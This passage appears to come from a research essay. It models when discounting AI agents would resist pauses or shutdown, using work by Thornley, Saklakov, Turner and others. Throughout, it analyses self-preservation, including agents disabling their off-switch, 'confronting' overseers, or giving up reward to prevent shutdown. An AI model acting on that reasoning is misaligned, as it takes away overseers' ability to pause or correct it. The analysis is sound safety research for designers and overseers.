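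Lattimore and Hutter give a more general condition for an undiscounted agent to have a best plan. They assume that, whatever the agent does, the expected value of the rewards still to come shrinks to zero over time. If the discount weights have a finite sum, every environment with bounded rewards meets this condition. Without discounting, the rewards themselves have to dwindle. A constant reward of r at every step fails the condition, and so do rewards of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, because the sum of the remaining rewards is always infinite. A finite queue of tasks meets it. Lattimore and Hutter find this approach elegant because an environment can encode more complicated preferences about timing than a discount function can, but they note that the person in charge of the agent loses a direct way to adjust how short-sighted it is.

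Such limits are difficult to apply in practice. *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence* suggests that games such as chess meet them naturally, but *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) notes that there is no practical way to know whether an arbitrary program's rewards will stay within the bound. Exponential discounting would solve this, but it would give the least weight to the later part of a test, when the agent has probably learnt most. The 2011 paper therefore uses undiscounted rewards over trials of fixed length. This gives the agent a fixed lifetime, so if the trial's clock kept running during a pause of d steps, the agent would lose the reward from those steps.

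### Opportunities that shrink

Some opportunities shrink even when no one sets a deadline. Miller and Yampolskiy give the extreme example of an AI that emerges from a very rapid growth in intelligence and wants as much of the universe's resources as it can get. Because the universe is expanding, every nanosecond of delay puts some of those resources permanently out of reach. Miller and Yampolskiy use this loss to explain why the AI might put off repairing its own time-inconsistent preferences, since the repair would take a few nanoseconds. An overseer's pause would last far longer, so every pause would make this AI forfeit resources.

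Delay does shrink the region of the universe that we could ever affect, but only by a tiny share each year. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, calculates that this region loses about one part in 5 billion of its volume annually, or three galaxies out of some 20 billion, on the standard assumption that the universe's expansion will keep accelerating. A million-year delay would lose about 0.02% of the galaxies, and a billion-year delay about 20%. Ord concludes that there is little cause to rush, because a year's delay would be worthwhile if it improved the chance of success by even one part in 5 billion.

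For an undiscounted agent with this goal, the shrinkage has the same effect as a yearly discount factor of about 0.9999999998. A one-day pause reduces what the agent could achieve by roughly one part in 1.8 trillion. It would resist the pause if resisting carried no risk, but it would do better to accept if resisting added even a one-in-a-trillion chance of losing everything.

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, estimates how many potential human lives are lost when humanity delays settling the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own. The supercluster contains roughly 10¹³ stars. Bostrom assumes that advanced technology could draw 10⁴² computing operations per second from each star, and that simulating a human mind takes about 10¹⁷ operations per second. On these figures, each second of delay loses about 10²⁹ potential lives. A more conservative estimate, which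 allows only biological humans and 10 billion of them per star, still gives more than 10¹³ lives per second.

Bostrom concludes from this that preventing a catastrophe that would rule out settlement altogether matters more than settling quickly. Galaxies last for billions of years, while any delay that people today could cause or prevent would last years or decades. Such a delay would lose a minute share of the total, whereas the catastrophe would lose all of it. He estimates that reducing the risk of such a catastrophe by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than 10 million years. The formula for a fixed lifetime gives the same figure, since a delay of 10 million years loses d/H = 1% of a usable future that lasts a billion years.

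The same reasoning can lead an agent that does not discount to welcome a pause. Suppose an agent has 1,000 days left, and there is a 10% chance that a hidden fault will ruin all its work. A ten-day inspection takes up 1% of its remaining time. If the inspection would reduce the risk of ruin by more than about 0.9 percentage points, the agent expects to achieve more by pausing. This applies only if the agent and its overseer agree on what counts as ruin.

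Bostrom's ranking of safety over speed also depends on counting all the people who might ever live. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) instead asks when to launch a superintelligent AI if only people alive today matter. They have about 40 years left on average. A successful launch might extend that to 1,400 years, and an unsuccessful one might kill everyone. Waiting allows time for safety research, but some people will die before they can benefit.

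In that model, discounting future years of life makes the best launch date later if quality of life is the same before and after the launch. People who discount care less about the centuries they might gain, so they have less reason to hurry. People who don't discount would mind the delay more, because some of them would lose the benefit entirely. If life after the launch would be much better as well as longer, the effect can reverse, because people who discount also want the improvement soon.

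### Patient agents that act impatiently

All these agents know what their future rewards will be, or at least what to expect on average. *Myopia and Discounting* (Gabaix and Laibson, 2022) studies perfectly patient agents that have to estimate the value of future rewards. Their estimates get less reliable the further ahead they look, which makes them act as if they discounted those rewards.

Each agent starts with a general idea of how valuable such rewards tend to be, with mean μ and variance σᵤ². It then imagines the particular reward and gets a signal s, which is correct on average but contains random error. Its best estimate is a compromise between the two:

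estimate = μ + D(t) · (s − μ), where D(t) = 1/(1 + error variance at delay t / σᵤ²)

D(t) is close to 1 when the error is small, so the agent relies on the signal, but as the error grows, D(t) approaches 0 and the agent relies on the mean instead. If the mean is zero, the average estimate is D(t) times the true value, the same as if the agent discounted by D(t).

If the error variance grows in proportion to the delay, then D(t) = 1/(1 + αt), where α is the error variance at one step divided by σᵤ². This is hyperbolic discounting with k = α. Exponential discounting would require the error variance to grow exponentially, which Gabaix and Laibson consider implausible.

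In the Tuesday example with α = 1 and μ = 0, the agent's average estimate on Monday is 8 for the spoiled work and 10 for the good work, so on average it favours accepting the pause. On Tuesday it knows that the spoiled work is worth 16, but its average estimate for the good work is only 15, so on average it favours resisting. Its actual choice varies because its estimates contain random errors. If the error one day ahead has a standard deviation of 20, the agent chooses to resist 44% of the time when it decides on Monday and 54% of the time when it decides on Tuesday.

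According to Gabaix and Laibson, only the agent's information changes over time, though an observer who saw these choices would conclude that its preferences change. The agent does not want to restrict its later choices, because it expects to be better informed by then.

The result depends heavily on μ, the value the agent expects in general. With α = 1, its average estimate for the good work on Tuesday is 15 + μ/2, which exceeds 16 if μ is more than 2. An agent that expects its work to be worth 10 would estimate 20 and lean towards accepting. Gabaix and Laibson argue that the mean is often close to zero, because good and bad events are both common and because doing one thing means giving up another. A mean near zero seems less likely for an agent whose tasks nearly always bring some reward. They also show that the effect reverses when a reward is positive but smaller than the mean, so that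 the agent values the reward more highly the further away it is.

When monkeys make an abstract choice between a reward now and a reward later, they act as if they discounted by 10% per second, but they hardly discount at all in a similar task presented as foraging. Gabaix and Laibson attribute the difference to the monkeys' better understanding of foraging rather than to a change in their patience. They also cite similar findings in people, who tend to choose more patiently when they have more experience with that kind of decision or more time to think about it.

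A designer who makes an agent value rewards equally at all dates can't be sure that it will be indifferent to a pause that only delays its rewards. If the agent has to estimate what its work will be worth after the pause, it may accept a pause in a familiar task and resist the same pause in an unfamiliar one. Its discount function is already flat and needs no correction. The overseer could reduce the resistance by giving the agent reliable information about its situation after the pause, such as whether the task will still be there and how much reward it will get for finishing.

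## Patient agents facing repeated pauses or a permanent shutdown

An agent that earns r at every step loses at most 10r from a ten-step pause, however patient it is. This bound holds only if the agent is certain to resume and the overseer pauses it just once. If either condition fails, the loss can grow without limit as the discount factor γ approaches 1.

### A pause that may not end

A pause can turn into a shutdown because the inspection finds a fault, the money runs out or the restart fails. Let q be the chance that the agent never resumes, and V the value of its future without the pause. After a delaying pause of d steps, the same future is worth γ^d·V, and the agent gets it with probability 1 − q. So

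Loss = V[1 − (1 − q)γ^d]

An agent with discount factor γ expects future rewards worth V. If it is paused for d steps, with probability q of never restarting, the delay reduces that value by V(1 − γ^d) and the risk of permanent shutdown reduces it by a further qγ^d·V. With a steady reward of r per step, V is r/(1 − γ). The loss from the delay then never exceeds dr, but the loss from the risk grows with V as the agent becomes more patient.

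| Discount factor | Loss from a ten-step pause, certain to resume | Loss with a 1% chance of never resuming |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 6.51r | 6.55r |
| 0.99 | 9.56r | 10.47r |
| 0.999 | 9.96r | 19.86r |
| 0.9999 | 9.996r | 109.9r |

A 1% risk that a ten-step pause becomes permanent barely increases the expected loss for an agent with γ = 0.9, but it doubles the loss at γ = 0.999 and multiplies it by eleven at γ = 0.9999. For a pause of d steps with a risk q of permanent shutdown, the risk and the delay contribute equally to the loss when q = γ^(−d) − 1, which is close to d(1 − γ) for a patient agent. For a ten-step pause, this q is about 10.6% at γ = 0.99, 1% at γ = 0.999 and 0.1% at γ = 0.9999.

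As with the risk of a missed deadline, an overseer can reduce a very patient agent's loss more by lowering the risk of permanent shutdown than by shortening the pause. At γ = 0.9999, halving the pause cuts the loss from 110r to 105r, while halving the risk cuts it to 60r. At γ = 0.9, halving the pause cuts the loss from 6.55r to 4.15r, while halving the risk barely changes the loss.

Whether the agent resists depends on its own estimate of q. Thornley likewise treats the probabilities in his framework as the agent's beliefs, not objective chances. An agent that doubts it will be restarted may therefore resist being paused, even if its overseer fully intends to restart it.

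The loss grows without limit only if the amount of work does too. With the earlier queue of 50 tasks, a 1% risk of permanent shutdown lowers an undiscounted agent's expected reward by just 0.5r.

### A standing risk of shutdown

Saklakov models an agent that earns reward r per step while it runs. At each step, humans shut it down for good with probability p, after which it earns nothing. The agent can "confront" the humans, for example by disabling the off-switch. Confronting permanently removes the risk of shutdown, but the agent incurs a one-off penalty C and earns no reward during that step.

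If the agent never confronts, its chance of still running after t steps is (1 − p)^t. The value of its future is

V(accept) = r + γ(1 − p)r + γ²(1 − p)²r + … = r/(1 − γ(1 − p))

The risk of shutdown works like extra discounting, since it replaces γ with γ(1 − p). If the agent confronts at once, it pays C and then earns r at every step from the next one on:

V(confront) = −C + γr/(1 − γ)

With γ = 0.99 and p = 0.01, accepting the risk is worth 50.25r and confronting is worth 99r − C. The agent confronts if C is below 48.75r, so it would give up almost 49 steps' worth of reward to remove a 1% per-step risk. With γ = 0.9 and p = 0.1, it confronts only if C is below about 3.74r.

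In this model, the agent either confronts immediately or never does. The risk is the same at every step, so an agent that finds confrontation worthwhile gains nothing by waiting. The agent in the earlier example did better to wait because it knew when its pause would start.

Even if C is zero, an impatient agent doesn't confront. Saklakov shows that confronting then benefits the agent only if γ is above (1 − √p)/(1 − p), which simplifies to 1/(1 + √p). This threshold is about 0.91 for a 1% risk and about 0.67 for a 25% risk. It exists only because confronting takes up a step in which the agent could have earned r. If the agent could disable the switch without missing any work, it would gain from doing so whenever γ is above zero.

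The model also assumes that confrontation always succeeds. If it instead succeeds with probability s, and humans shut the agent down permanently when it fails, confronting is worth 99sr with γ = 0.99, p = 0.01 and C = 0. The agent then needs a success rate above 51% for confronting to be worthwhile. With γ = 0.999, it needs only about 9%. A more patient agent would accept much worse odds because it values a secured future so much more than one under constant risk.

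Saklakov then adds a game in which humans choose whether to trust the agent or shut it down first. If the agent's incentive to confront is zero or positive, peace is not a stable outcome, because the humans expect a confrontation and shut the agent down first. The game treats this incentive as fixed, although it depends on what the humans do. If p is zero, the incentive is −C − r, which is negative for every agent. The result therefore applies best to humans who trust an agent and still shut it down at some steady rate, as a company might when it retires old systems.

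### Pauses that keep coming

Saklakov doesn't consider pauses, but the model is easy to adapt (own illustration). Suppose that after each step of work there is a probability p of a pause lasting d steps, after which the agent always resumes. Let W be the value of its future at the start of a working step. The agent earns r now. At the next step it has W again with probability 1 − p, or a pause followed by W with probability p. So

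W = r + γ(1 − p)W + γpγ^d·W

which gives W = r/(1 − γ(1 − p + pγ^d)).

With γ = 0.99, p = 0.01 and ten-step pauses, W is 91.35r. Confronting is still worth 99r − C, so the largest C at which the agent would confront drops from 48.75r for a permanent shutdown to 7.65r. Pauses therefore seem to be a minor problem compared with shutdowns at this γ, but the largest such C rises quickly as the agent becomes more patient.

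| Discount factor | Most it would pay to avoid one ten-step pause now | Most it would pay to end a 1% risk of ten-step pauses | Most it would pay to end a 1% risk of shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 6.5r | Nothing | Nothing |
| 0.99 | 9.6r | 7.65r | 48.75r |
| 0.999 | 9.96r | 89r | 908r |
| 0.9999 | 9.996r | 908r | 9,900r |

The agent with γ = 0.99 would give up more reward to avoid one pause now than to end all future pauses. The next pause is on average about a hundred steps away, so the agent discounts it heavily, and confronting also uses up a step of work. The agents with higher discount factors give much more weight to the long series of pauses after the first.

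The agent works for an average of 100 steps between pauses, and each pause lasts ten steps. In the long run, pauses therefore take up one-eleventh of its time and reduce its average reward by the same share. The discounted value of this permanent loss is about r/(11(1 − γ)), which grows without limit as γ approaches 1. The agent still loses at most 10r from each pause, measured when the pause happens, but the total grows because a more patient agent gives more weight to later pauses.

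This also means that an agent's reaction to one pause doesn't reliably predict its reaction to a policy of repeated pauses. If an agent with γ = 0.999 must give up 50r to disable the pause mechanism, it won't do so to avoid a single pause, but it will if it concludes that the overseer plans to keep pausing it at this rate. Announcing that pauses will be routine could therefore provoke resistance even if no single pause would.

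This result again depends on the assumption that the work never ends. If the agent has a queue of 50 tasks and γ = 0.999, the same risk of recurring pauses lowers the queue's value by only about 0.12r, because the agent still finishes every task. A 1% risk of permanent shutdown at each step lowers the queue's value by about 10r.

### Thornley's theorem on patience

These calculations all use exponential discounting. Thornley proves a more general result, his Third Theorem, about any agent that will sometimes give up a smaller reward now for a larger one later. The theorem doesn't require a discount function. It assumes only that the agent's preferences meet a few conditions:

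- Its preference between two options doesn't depend on which other options are available.
- It is indifferent between two histories if they have the same reward at each step and any shutdown comes at the same time.
- It can compare any two options, so it either prefers one or is exactly indifferent.
- Its preferences are transitive: if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C.

The agent must also be patient in at least some cases. If a history H gives the agent a reward of i at an early step and j at a later one, patience means that it prefers H⁺ to H and H to H⁻. H⁺ lowers the early reward by e and raises the later one by some larger amount, while H⁻ raises the early reward by e and lowers the later one by some larger amount.

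Let S be a history that matches H until just before the later step, when someone presses the shutdown button. The agent can compare H with S, so there are three cases.

1. If it prefers H to S, then it also prefers H⁺ to S, because it prefers H⁺ to H. It would give up e early on and avoid the shutdown.
2. If it prefers S to H, then it also prefers S to H⁻, because it prefers H to H⁻. It would give up the extra e in H⁻ and have someone shut it down.
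3. If it is indifferent between H and S, it prefers H⁺ to S and S to H⁻, so both conclusions follow.

In every case, the agent is willing to give up some early reward to prevent a shutdown or to cause one. The more patient it is, the more early reward it will give up for a given later gain.

Thornley gives the example of a fact-finding agent that would rather discover 101 facts at step 2 than 50 at step 1. This requires little patience, since an exponential discounter has this preference if γ is above about 0.495. Suppose the agent is also indifferent between shutting down at step 2 and running through step 2 without finding anything. It would then give up 50 facts at step 1 to prevent a shutdown at step 2, if that let it discover 101 facts at step 2. An exponential discounter with γ = 0.9 would give up as many as 90 facts, and one with γ = 0.99 as many as 99.

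The theorem doesn't show that an agent will ever have the chance to make such a trade, or that the sacrifice needed to resist will be small enough for the agent to accept. Thornley concludes that we can't rely on the size of that sacrifice to keep a useful agent from resisting, since making an agent less patient also tends to make it less useful.

The theorem's implications for pauses are less clear. Its three cases still hold if any other history replaces S, including one with a pause. But an agent that is shut down can't collect the later gain, so it has to stay on for the early sacrifice to be worthwhile. If a pause only delays the gain, the agent could make the sacrifice, accept the pause and collect the gain afterwards, so its willingness to invest in the future gives it no particular reason to resist.

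Suppose the agent in the example faces a pause that delays it by one step, instead of a shutdown. If it accepts the pause, it finds 50 facts at step 1 and 101 at step 3. If it gives up the 50 facts to prevent the pause, it finds the 101 at step 2. For an exponential discounter, finding the 101 facts one step earlier is worth 101γ(1 − γ), which is at most 25.25, so it never gives up the 50. It would give up at most about 9 facts at γ = 0.9 and 1 at γ = 0.99. In this range, a more patient agent gives up less to prevent a pause, whereas it would give up more to prevent a shutdown.

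If the pause would destroy the 101 facts, the example works as it does for a shutdown. If the pause delays them but might become permanent, an agent that does not discount would give up the 50 facts only if the chance of never resuming is above 49.5%.

### How many goals favour staying on

The examples so far use agents that earn nothing while they are off. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) ask more broadly how often avoiding shutdown is the best choice across all the rewards an agent might have. Their agent moves between a finite number of states, each with its own reward. Shutdown is usually a terminal state, which the agent can never leave. The shutdown state has a reward like any other, so some goals favour it.

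A reward function assigns a reward to each state, and shuffling which state gets which reward produces other versions of it. "Most" reward functions favour one option over another if, whatever the starting assignment, at least as many of the shuffled versions favour the first option as favour the second.

Patience can make an agent less likely to choose shutdown, as a small example shows (own illustration). An agent can go straight to shutdown or enter a corridor that leads to nine rooms, and it can stay in any of the rooms. Every state has a different reward, assigned at random. An agent with γ = 0 considers only the next state's reward, so it chooses shutdown over the corridor half the time. An agent that maximises its average reward ignores the corridor's reward and heads for the best of the ten places where it can stay, so it chooses shutdown only one time in ten.

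Turner and colleagues prove that, for any discount factor γ, most reward functions favour an option if its possible futures include a copy of all the futures available under the alternative. This requires an exact symmetry that few environments have. Their result for agents that maximise average reward has conditions that are easier to meet. These agents tend not to end up in any one particular state when there are others they could stay in. Shutdown is a terminal state, which they can't leave, so they tend to avoid it altogether.

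For γ close to 1, the paper proves less. It defines an agent's power in a state as roughly the reward per step the agent could achieve from that state, averaged over its possible reward functions. Power changes smoothly with γ, so an action that strictly increases power at γ = 1 also does so when γ is close enough to 1. But the paper leaves open whether such actions also tend to be optimal when γ is close to 1, and it only conjectures that very patient agents tend to accumulate resources. An option with more power also isn't always better. In one of the paper's examples, it is the best choice for only a third of randomly drawn reward functions, because it is a detour for the others.

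Saklakov cites this work as proof that almost all reward functions lead an agent to avoid shutdown, but the theorems guarantee only that at least half of the shuffled versions of a reward function do not favour shutdown. The share can be much higher when there are many alternatives to shutdown. Saklakov's own threshold also shows that many impatient agents would accept the risk of shutdown.

A temporary pause is not a terminal state. Turner and colleagues give the example of a robot that could stand idle in the middle of a room. Their result implies that a robot maximising average reward tends not to stay there forever, but it may still pass through. An agent may pass through a pause in a similar way, except that somebody else decides when the pause ends.

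Another of their results limits the effect of a short pause. If an agent can move between two states in one step in either direction, the difference in power between them is at most (1 − γ) times the range of possible rewards. With rewards between 0 and 1, that is 0.1 at γ = 0.9 and 0.001 at γ = 0.999. Power is a reward per step, so converting it back to a total gives a difference of at most one step's reward, which is also the most an agent can lose from a single one-step pause.

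Recurring pauses are harder to classify because the agent never reaches a terminal state but spends a fixed share of its time paused. An agent that maximises average reward has a reason to end the pauses if it gets less reward while paused than while working. The theorems about shuffled rewards don't establish whether it does, and in the adapted version of Saklakov's model this is an assumption.

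### Thorstad's objections

Two papers from June 2026 question whether we can learn much about real AI systems from these theorems. Both mainly address arguments that AI could cause an existential catastrophe, a much stronger claim than that an agent would resist a pause.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, makes three objections to Turner and colleagues. The first is that their theorems are mostly about avoiding shutdown, which is different from seeking to disempower humanity. This objection matters for the catastrophe argument, but it doesn't weaken the case that patient agents resist shutdown.

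In the second objection, the shutdown state is replaced with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave, where it might, for example, count sheep. If having more states makes a region more attractive, most reward functions should favour Dreamland, and designers would have an easy way to make agents switch themselves off. If a sophisticated agent would instead see that Dreamland is much the same as shutdown, we can't predict how it would treat shutdown by counting states either.

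This is a strong objection to counting. Thorstad sets aside the average-reward result that Turner and colleagues base their claim about shutdown on, but the objection applies there too, since Dreamland can offer more places to stay than the outside world. The objection doesn't affect Saklakov's calculation, because an agent that earns r only by working gets nothing in Dreamland, however large it is, and would give up just as much reward to stay out.

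The third objection is that we can learn little about how a real agent will behave by shuffling its rewards. Someone who values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100 would become a robber if the two values were swapped, but that doesn't mean they were close to being one. Training doesn't assign rewards at random, so the share of shuffled goals that favour staying on is not the probability that a trained agent will resist. This objection seems right. The calculations for a known goal still hold, but someone has to show that a real system has such a goal.

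In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) makes a related criticism of a theorem by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar. They consider an agent that can shut down or move to other states in a situation its training didn't cover. Suppose its reward function favours shutdown. If γ is high enough, swapping the rewards for shutdown and a state the agent can keep returning to produces a function that doesn't favour shutdown. γ must be high because the agent may have to wait to reach that state and to return to it. The conclusion that resistance is likely also assumes that all reward functions compatible with training are equally probable. Thorstad rejects this assumption because a system that has learned not to steal garden snakes is unlikely to steal an albino one.

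The same paper responds to Thornley, but only to his First Theorem, which doesn't involve patience. In that theorem, the agent's actions affect only the chance that someone presses the shutdown button. If the agent prefers that nobody press the button, and meets certain conditions, it will try to prevent the press. Thorstad replies that the theorem leaves out the request to shut down, which can change the agent's choice in two ways.

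One reply is that a request to stop gives the agent evidence that carrying on would be disastrous. Patience strengthens this reply, as in the earlier example of an undiscounted agent that welcomed an inspection. An exponential discounter benefits from accepting a ten-step pause if the pause removes a risk of ruin above 1 − γ^10, which is 65% at γ = 0.9 but only 1% at γ = 0.999 (own illustration). The reply is weaker for routine pauses. A request to free up a machine for the afternoon doesn't suggest that anything is wrong, so it gives the agent no new reason to stop.

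The other is that the agent may care about the request itself. Thorstad's dog would rather eat what it finds on a walk, but drops it when told to. Similarly, an agent might prefer to keep working but still prefer to stop when asked. The paper doesn't apply this to the Third Theorem, but it could. An agent that cares about obedience may not be indifferent between two histories with the same rewards and the same shutdown time if it disobeyed a request in one of them. It would then fail one of the theorem's conditions.

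Thornley worries that a trained aversion to interfering with the button might not cover every method of interference, or might be too weak when a lot is at stake. Whether it is too weak depends directly on the agent's patience. Suppose the agent treats interference as a one-off loss of 100r. If the risk of shutdown is 1% per step, this aversion stops an agent with γ = 0.99, which would give up at most 48.75r to remove the risk, but not one with γ = 0.999, which would give up as much as 908r. If the agent instead faces recurring ten-step pauses, the same aversion is enough at γ = 0.999 but not at γ = 0.9999. A designer who makes such an agent more patient would also have to strengthen the aversion, roughly in proportion to 1/(1 − γ).

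## Naive hyperbolic discounters, who change their minds as the pause approaches

For a hyperbolic discounter, unlike an exponential one, the share of a reward's value that a pause removes depends on how close the reward is. A reward R due in T steps is worth R/(1 + kT) to it, and a delaying pause of d steps lowers that to R/(1 + k(T + d)). The pause therefore removes this fraction of the original value (own illustration):

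kd / (1 + k(T + d))

T appears only in the denominator, so the fraction grows as the reward gets closer. The table shows this fraction for a ten-step pause. The last column assumes the agent can resist only by spoiling 30% of its work.

| Steps until the reward | Share lost, hyperbolic (k = 1) | Share lost, exponential (γ = 0.9) | Hyperbolic agent's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9% | 65% | Accept |
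| 30 | 24% | 65% | Accept |
| 10 | 48% | 65% | Resist |
| 1 | 83% | 65% | Resist |
| 0 | 91% | 65% | Resist |

The exponential discounter would resist the pause however far away the reward is. The hyperbolic discounter accepts the pause when the reward is at least 23 steps away and resists it when the reward is 22 or fewer steps away. A naive hyperbolic discounter doesn't foresee this change, so at 100 steps it plans to accept the pause and expects to do so.

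### Agreeing on Monday, resisting on Tuesday

Miller and Yampolskiy chose the numbers in the Tuesday example to produce such a switch with k = 1. On Monday, the good work is two days away and worth 30/3 = 10 to the agent, while the spoiled work is one day away and worth 16/2 = 8. On Tuesday, the spoiled work is immediate and worth the full 16, while the good work is one day away and worth 30/2 = 15. So the agent agrees to the pause on Monday and resists it on Tuesday.

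The agent changes its mind because a one-day wait matters more to it when the wait starts immediately. It isn't hiding a plan to resist on Monday, and it learns nothing new overnight.

If k is at most 0.875, the agent accepts the pause on both Monday and Tuesday. If k is above 0.875 but at most 7, it accepts on Monday and changes its mind on Tuesday. If k is above 7, it resists on both days. But if the overseer asks on Sunday, every hyperbolic discounter agrees, however large its k. An overseer who gives enough notice can therefore always get a hyperbolic discounter to agree, whereas notice made no difference to an exponential discounter.

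The agent switches the other way in the reversed example, where it has to give up 16 on Tuesday to save a result worth 30 on Wednesday. On Monday, resisting is worth −8 + 10 = +2, so the agent plans to resist. On Tuesday, resisting is worth −16 + 15 = −1, so the agent lets the pause go ahead.

*Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) uses the same figures for a person who considers joining a gym. Joining has a reward of −1, exercising a step later has a reward of −16, and the benefit a step after that is a reward of 30. Before the person joins, the whole plan is worth −1 − 8 + 10 = +1. Once the person has joined, exercising is worth −1, so a naive person joins but doesn't exercise. An agent facing a forfeiting pause could similarly accept a reward of −1 on Monday to prepare its resistance and then not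 resist. If an overseer found the preparations, they would be good evidence of what the agent planned on Monday but poor evidence of what it would do on Tuesday.

### Why other discounters change their plans

Lattimore and Hutter work out exactly which agents keep to their plans. They allow an agent's weights to change as it ages, so write w_k(t) for the weight that the agent at age k gives to a reward on date t. Their theorem states that the agent is time-consistent in every environment if and only if, for each age k, there is a fixed positive number α_k such that

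w_k(t) = α_k · w₁(t) for every date t from k onwards.

One direction of the proof is short. If the weights at two ages differ only by a multiplier, the value of every plan differs by the same multiplier, so the same plan is best at both ages.

For the other direction, suppose the agent's only choice is between a reward r₁ on date t₁ and a reward r₂ on date t₂, with the rewards set so that it is indifferent at age 1. A consistent agent must also be indifferent at age k, because otherwise a slight change to one reward would make it prefer different rewards at the two ages. The ratio between the two dates' weights is therefore the same at both ages. This holds for any pair of dates, so the weights at age k must all be the same multiple of the weights at age 1.

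When the weights depend only on delay, the condition becomes D(t) = α · D(t + 1) for every t. Since D(0) = 1, this gives D(t) = (1/α)ᵗ, which is exponential discounting with γ = 1/α. This is Strotz's result that only exponential discounting is consistent.

Hyperbolic discounting fails the condition, as the Tuesday example shows. The agent with k = 1 gives Wednesday two-thirds of Tuesday's weight on Monday, but only half on Tuesday. The spoiled work is worth 16/30 of the good work, or about 0.53, which lies between the two ratios, so the agent accepts the pause on Monday and resists it on Tuesday. If the spoiled work were worth 14, the agent would accept the pause on both days, and if it were worth 21, the agent would resist on both.

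Small inconsistencies in discounting do limited harm. Lattimore and Hutter show that the agent's loss from changing its plans, judged by its original weights, is at most the sum of the differences between the weights it uses at different times. Rounding errors in an exponential discounter therefore shouldn't cause serious reversals. But the differences add up over a long life, and in one of their examples the loss comes close to this maximum.

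Miller and Yampolskiy argue that if an advanced AI's goals emerge unpredictably from its code, they will almost certainly be time-inconsistent, because so few discount functions are consistent. This argument is open to Thorstad's objection to counting goals, since training doesn't pick a discount function at random.

### A special weight on the present

Economists often use a simpler function that also produces reversals, called quasi-hyperbolic or (β, δ) discounting. It gives full weight to a reward now and a weight of βδᵗ to a reward t steps away. Here δ works like an exponential discount factor, and β, which is between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of everything that isn't immediate. With β = 0.5 and δ = 0.99, the weights are 1, 0.495, 0.490, 0.485, and so on. Edmund Phelps and Robert Pollak proposed this form in 1968. *Doing It Now or Later* (O'Donoghue and Rabin, 1999) uses it to compare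 naive people with people who have the same preferences but aren't naive.

A pause that delays an immediate reward by d steps reduces its discounted value by a fraction 1 − βδᵈ. If the reward is at least one step away, the reduction is only 1 − δᵈ, the same as for an exponential discounter. For the agent with β = 0.5 and δ = 0.99, a ten-step pause reduces the value of an immediate reward by 55%, but the value of a later reward by less than 10%.

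This agent therefore loses the largest share of the reward's value when the pause begins just before it would collect. The pause's length matters much less, since even a one-step pause reduces the value of an immediate reward by 50.5%. An overseer would reduce the agent's loss more by letting it collect first than by cutting the pause from ten steps to one. For a hyperbolic discounter with k = 1, both measures help a good deal, because a one-step pause reduces the value of an immediate reward by 50% and a ten-step pause reduces it by 91%.

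When rewards arrive steadily, present bias can make the agent resist less. Suppose it earns r at every step and can prevent a ten-step pause by giving up some reward when the pause begins. One step earlier, it plans to give up as much as 9.56r. When the pause begins, it will give up at most 5.28r, because the reward it gives up now has full weight, while nine of the ten rewards it would save have about half. If preventing the pause requires giving up 7r, the agent plans to resist and then accepts the pause.

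### Always about to resist

O'Donoghue and Rabin give the example of someone who has to write a report on one of the next four Saturdays and will miss that week's film. The films are worth 3, 5, 8 and 13 to this person, in that order, and β is 0.5 with no other discounting. A time-consistent person writes the report in the first week and misses the worst film. A naive person puts it off, because missing next week's film counts as a loss of only 2.5, compared with 3 for missing today's. The same comparison leads them to put it off again in the second week (4 against 5) and the third (6.5 against 8), so they miss the best film.

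A compulsory pause can work in the same way. Suppose an overseer needs to pause an agent for one day out of four and lets the agent choose the day. The agent would lose 3 units of reward if paused on the first day, 5 on the second, 8 on the third and 13 on the fourth. The naive agent puts off the pause until the last day and loses 13, although on each of the first three days it expects to accept the pause the next day. By the definition used here it is resisting, because it gives up reward to delay the pause.

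O'Donoghue and Rabin prove that naive people never do a task earlier than time-consistent people if its costs are immediate, and never later if its rewards are immediate. In the Tuesday example, resisting brings an immediate reward, so the naive agent resists too soon. When resisting has an immediate cost, the agent tends to put it off, and can do so forever if there is no deadline.

O'Donoghue and Rabin (2000), in *Choice and Procrastination*, study tasks with no deadline, and their model fits an agent that could disable its off-switch on any day. Suppose disabling the switch costs c once and saves the agent b at every later step, because its overseer can no longer pause it. If the agent acts now instead of at the next step, it gains one extra b, which is worth βδb to it. It also bears the cost at full weight instead of at weight βδ. It therefore waits if

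c(1 − βδ) > βδb

With β = 0.5 and δ = 0.99, the agent waits whenever c is above 0.98b, but it still plans to disable the switch at the next step as long as c is below 99b. For any cost between those two figures, it keeps planning to disable the switch at the next step and never does. With a milder bias of β = 0.95, this range narrows to between about 15.8b and 99b. An exponential discounter with γ = 0.99 would disable the switch immediately throughout both ranges.

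In *Choice and Procrastination*, whether a person plans to do a task depends mainly on its long-run benefit, but whether they ever do it depends on how much they must give up now and how much a short delay would lose. Adding a better option can therefore stop someone from acting at all. Suppose the agent with β = 0.5 knows a crude way to disable the switch that gives up 2 units of reward now and saves 3 per step. It would act at once. But if it learned, before acting, of a thorough method that gives up 8 now and saves 4 per step, it would plan to use that method at the next step, and at each step it would put it off again.

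An overseer shouldn't treat this delay as a safeguard, because it ends when the agent has one last chance to act. The agent then compares the cost c with the full discounted benefit, and it disables its switch if c is below 49.5b. If c is 16b, for example, the agent might leave the switch alone for years and then disable it on the day the overseer announces that engineers will lock it the next day.

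Lattimore and Hutter's agent, which looks only one step ahead and so never collects its growing reward, also reacts to deadlines. If an overseer announced at the start that the agent would be shut down at the next step, it would take the initial 1/2 immediately instead of planning to collect 2/3. The shutdown would leave it better off, because otherwise it would keep postponing collection. Yet it would give up as much as 1/6, the difference between the two rewards, to prevent the shutdown. Programs that play games such as chess often discount in the same way, by looking a fixed number of moves ahead. Lattimore and Hutter observe that serious inconsistency seems rare in such programs, presumably because few games offer rewards that keep growing while the player waits.

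### A test with a planning program

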